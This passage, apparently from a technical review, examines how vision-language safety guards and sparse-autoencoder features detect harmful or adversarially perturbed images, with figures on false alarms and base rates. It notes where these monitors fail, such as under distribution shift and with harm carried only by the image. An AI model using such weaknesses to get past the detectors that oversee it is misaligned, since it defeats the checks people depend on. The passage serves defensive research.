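Whether an image counts as harmful also depends on the rules being applied. SingGuard takes its rules as input, so an operator could in principle prohibit real violence but allow film stills. In tests where the rules changed from case to case, its most careful mode was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. A guard may therefore fail to apply a distinction even when its rules state it correctly.

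### Why a guard's failure does not show that its features are silent

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to label conversations about an image, based on either the user's prompt or the assistant's reply. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, they state that it is not meant to be an image safety classifier. Its rules cover replies that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes, so a photograph of a pistol with no request attached may not break any of them.

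The guard did much better on its intended task. In Chi and colleagues' own tests, it had an F1 of 0.938 and a false-alarm rate of 1.6% on replies, compared with 0.733 and 5.2% on prompts. They attribute the difference to ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to buy "this" beside a picture of several objects. The guard's F1 on replies about violent crimes was 0.839, far above its score on violent images.

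A weapon feature could therefore fire strongly inside the guard while the guard outputs "safe", because its training tied that output to requests and replies rather than objects. Formatting is another possible cause, since the comparison counts an unreadable answer as wrong, but it probably explains little because the same guard scored 0.83 on sexual images.

Resolving this requires examining the guard's activations. If a simple classifier trained on them separates weapon images from matched controls but the guard's answers do not, the guard represents the difference without using it, as Zhou's models did with distance.

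A high score is equally weak evidence about a guard model's features, because the model could identify violent images from police tape or flashing lights without having a feature for violence.

### Detecting manipulated pixels

SAE features have already worked as an image detector, but for a different danger. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), published in May, describes SAEgis, a method for detecting optimised pixel perturbations. It works in four steps:

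1. The researchers train SAEs inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500,000 ordinary samples. Each SAE has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time.
2. They run 800 clean and 100 perturbed images through the model and score each feature on each image. They keep the 256 features whose average score rises most on the perturbed images.
3. For a new image, they count how many of these 256 features fire at each image token and take the average.
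4. They flag the image if its average exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 2% of 100 other clean images would exceed it.

The score in step 2 rewards both strong and widespread activation:

scoreᵢ = strongest activation of feature i × log(1 + number of image tokens where it fires)

The strongest version of SAEgis averages the counts from three layers. The tests covered natural and medical images and three published attacks, with 100 clean and 100 perturbed images in each test. The false-alarm rate can therefore be calculated from the reported precision and recall. For example, 99 detections at a precision of 98% imply about 2 false alarms.

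| Test | Perturbed images detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset and attack | 91–100% | 0–5% |
| Different dataset | 90–100% | 1–22% |
| Different attack | 90–99% | 0–2% |

These are strong results, but the 2% target holds only when new images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The 22% rate came from choosing the features and threshold with medical images and then testing on natural ones. A harm feature's threshold could miss its target in the same way if it were set on, for instance, holiday photographs and then applied to screenshots.

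SAEgis detects whether an image has been manipulated, not whether its content is harmful. It selects features by contrasting perturbed images with clean ones, so nothing in the procedure favours a feature that fires on weapons. It treats an unaltered photograph of a shooting as clean and a slightly altered photograph of a kitten as an attack. One of the best places for the SAE was the first block of the vision encoder, which mainly represents textures and edges. This also suggests that the method relies more on low-level changes than on what the picture shows.

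The researchers also tested whether the SAE's reconstruction error could reveal perturbed images, but it differed negligibly between clean and perturbed ones. A low error is therefore no evidence that an image has not been manipulated.

### Detection and control

A signal that reveals harm may be of little use for preventing it. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) proposed that safety tests measure both how well harm can be detected and how well it can be controlled. The tests would check whether a harm signal is readable from the activations, whether it depends on the image and text together, and whether editing features changes it without affecting harmless inputs.

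Researchers studied harm that arises from combining an image and a text that each seem harmless, as can happen in a scam. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 24 of LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5-9B, and trained separate classifiers on the models' activations.

In Qwen, a classifier identified the type of input with 88% accuracy on unfamiliar groups of examples. But the average probability it assigned to this combined harm was 0.81 for the image and text together and 0.82 for the text alone, so the signal did not depend on the picture.

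To isolate the contribution of the combination, Park and colleagues also used a residual:

r = h(image and text) − h(image) − h(text) + average h(harmless pairs)

Here h is the model's average activation for each version of the input. In LlavaGuard, a classifier trained on r was 98% accurate, and the probability it assigned to combined harm fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without the image. This is much better evidence that a signal reflects both parts of the input.

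LlavaGuard's signal was also easier to edit than Qwen's. Clamping 4 to 8 SAE features removed it and left harmless inputs correctly classified. Clamping only one feature made the classifier label harmless inputs as openly harmful. In Qwen, no number of clamped features both removed the signal and reliably left harmless inputs correctly classified.

However, the signal in these editing tests came from a classifier that reads the SAE features, so editing the features could change the signal without changing the model's answers. The effect on answers was small. On 200 requests with this kind of combined harm, LlavaGuard's rate of unsafe answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. The edit caused no measured failures on 200 harmless requests. DACO, which steers many features across several layers, achieved much larger safety gains with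 only a small rise in over-refusal.

Neither Park and colleagues nor the SAEgis study reports a separate result for scam or phishing images. The evidence for Claude 3 Sonnet's scam-email feature comes only from text, and the nearest image result is that Sonnet's backdoor feature responds to keylogger advertisements. None of this work tests whether an SAE feature can distinguish a phishing page from a lesson about phishing.

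A detector can be useful even when its signal is hard to control, because it can trigger a separate refusal. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated this in two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router scores many small subnetworks, called experts, to choose which ones process each token. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the router's scores at the last token of the prompt, without using an SAE. If the classifier predicts harm, the system gives a fixed refusal before the model starts to answer.

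The first row of the table shows false refusals, and the other rows show harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Each row gives results without and with the detector.

| Request | Qwen3-VL-30B | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Safe image and text | 3.0% → 5.5% | 3.0% → 12.0% |
| Safe image, unsafe text | 15.0% → 0.0% | 74.0% → 0.5% |
| Each safe alone, unsafe together | 50.5% → 2.0% | 97.0% → 1.0% |
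| Unsafe image, safe text | 84.5% → 14.5% | 93.0% → 13.5% |

Steering the same router scores did far less, lowering Qwen's rate of unsafe answers by one point at most when the images were unsafe and the text was safe. The experts Yang and colleagues chose to steer also had little relation to those that mattered most to the detector. Zhou similarly found that changing attention heads or neurons and steering activations did not remove the excavator bias. Basing Qwen's decision on its own representation of distance worked better, raising the share of far scenes it correctly called safe from 36% to 58% at the same sensitivity.

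Requests that paired an unsafe image with safe text were the hardest case for the detector. When Yang and colleagues left them out of its training data, the rate of unsafe answers to them rose from 14.5% to 83.4%. Training on the other types of harmful request, most of which had unsafe text, therefore did little to help the detector recognise harm that was only in the image.

The detector also reduced unsafe answers to zero on two unfamiliar benchmarks, but these contained only unsafe requests, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. Kimi-VL's accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell from 43% to 37%, which suggests that some of these questions triggered refusals.

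### How many alerts are correct

A detector that scores well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because harmful images are usually a small minority. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are harmful, and a feature fires on 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful images and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
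|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are correct, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of images that are harmful, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Catching more harmful images would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the feature caught every harmful image, only 17% of alerts would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 48%.

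If half the images in a test set were harmful, about 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct and its F1 would be 0.92. If 1% were harmful, its F1 would be 0.26. The scores in SingGuard's comparison therefore cannot show how many false alarms a guard would produce on ordinary traffic.

Suppose that 1% of requests to Qwen3-VL combined an unsafe image with safe text and the rest were harmless. If Yang and colleagues' detector caught 85.5% of the unsafe requests and wrongly refused 5.5% of the harmless ones, only about 14% of its refusals would be correct.

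An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which kinds of images cause the errors. If 200 of the 9,900 harmless images showed toy guns, kitchen knives or film violence, and a feature fired on 80% of those, those images alone would cause 160 false alarms, more than the 90 correct alerts. A cookery site or a film archive would have many more such images, and so many more false alarms.

When only 15% of alerts are correct, an alert can justify a second check but is a poor reason to refuse a request. SingGuard has a mode that works this way, answering quickly when it is confident and otherwise reasoning through the rules. If a second check had the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent, it would pass on 81 of the 90 correct alerts and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 77% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the system would miss 19 of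 the 100 harmful images instead of 10. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both checks would make some of the same mistakes on toy guns and film stills.
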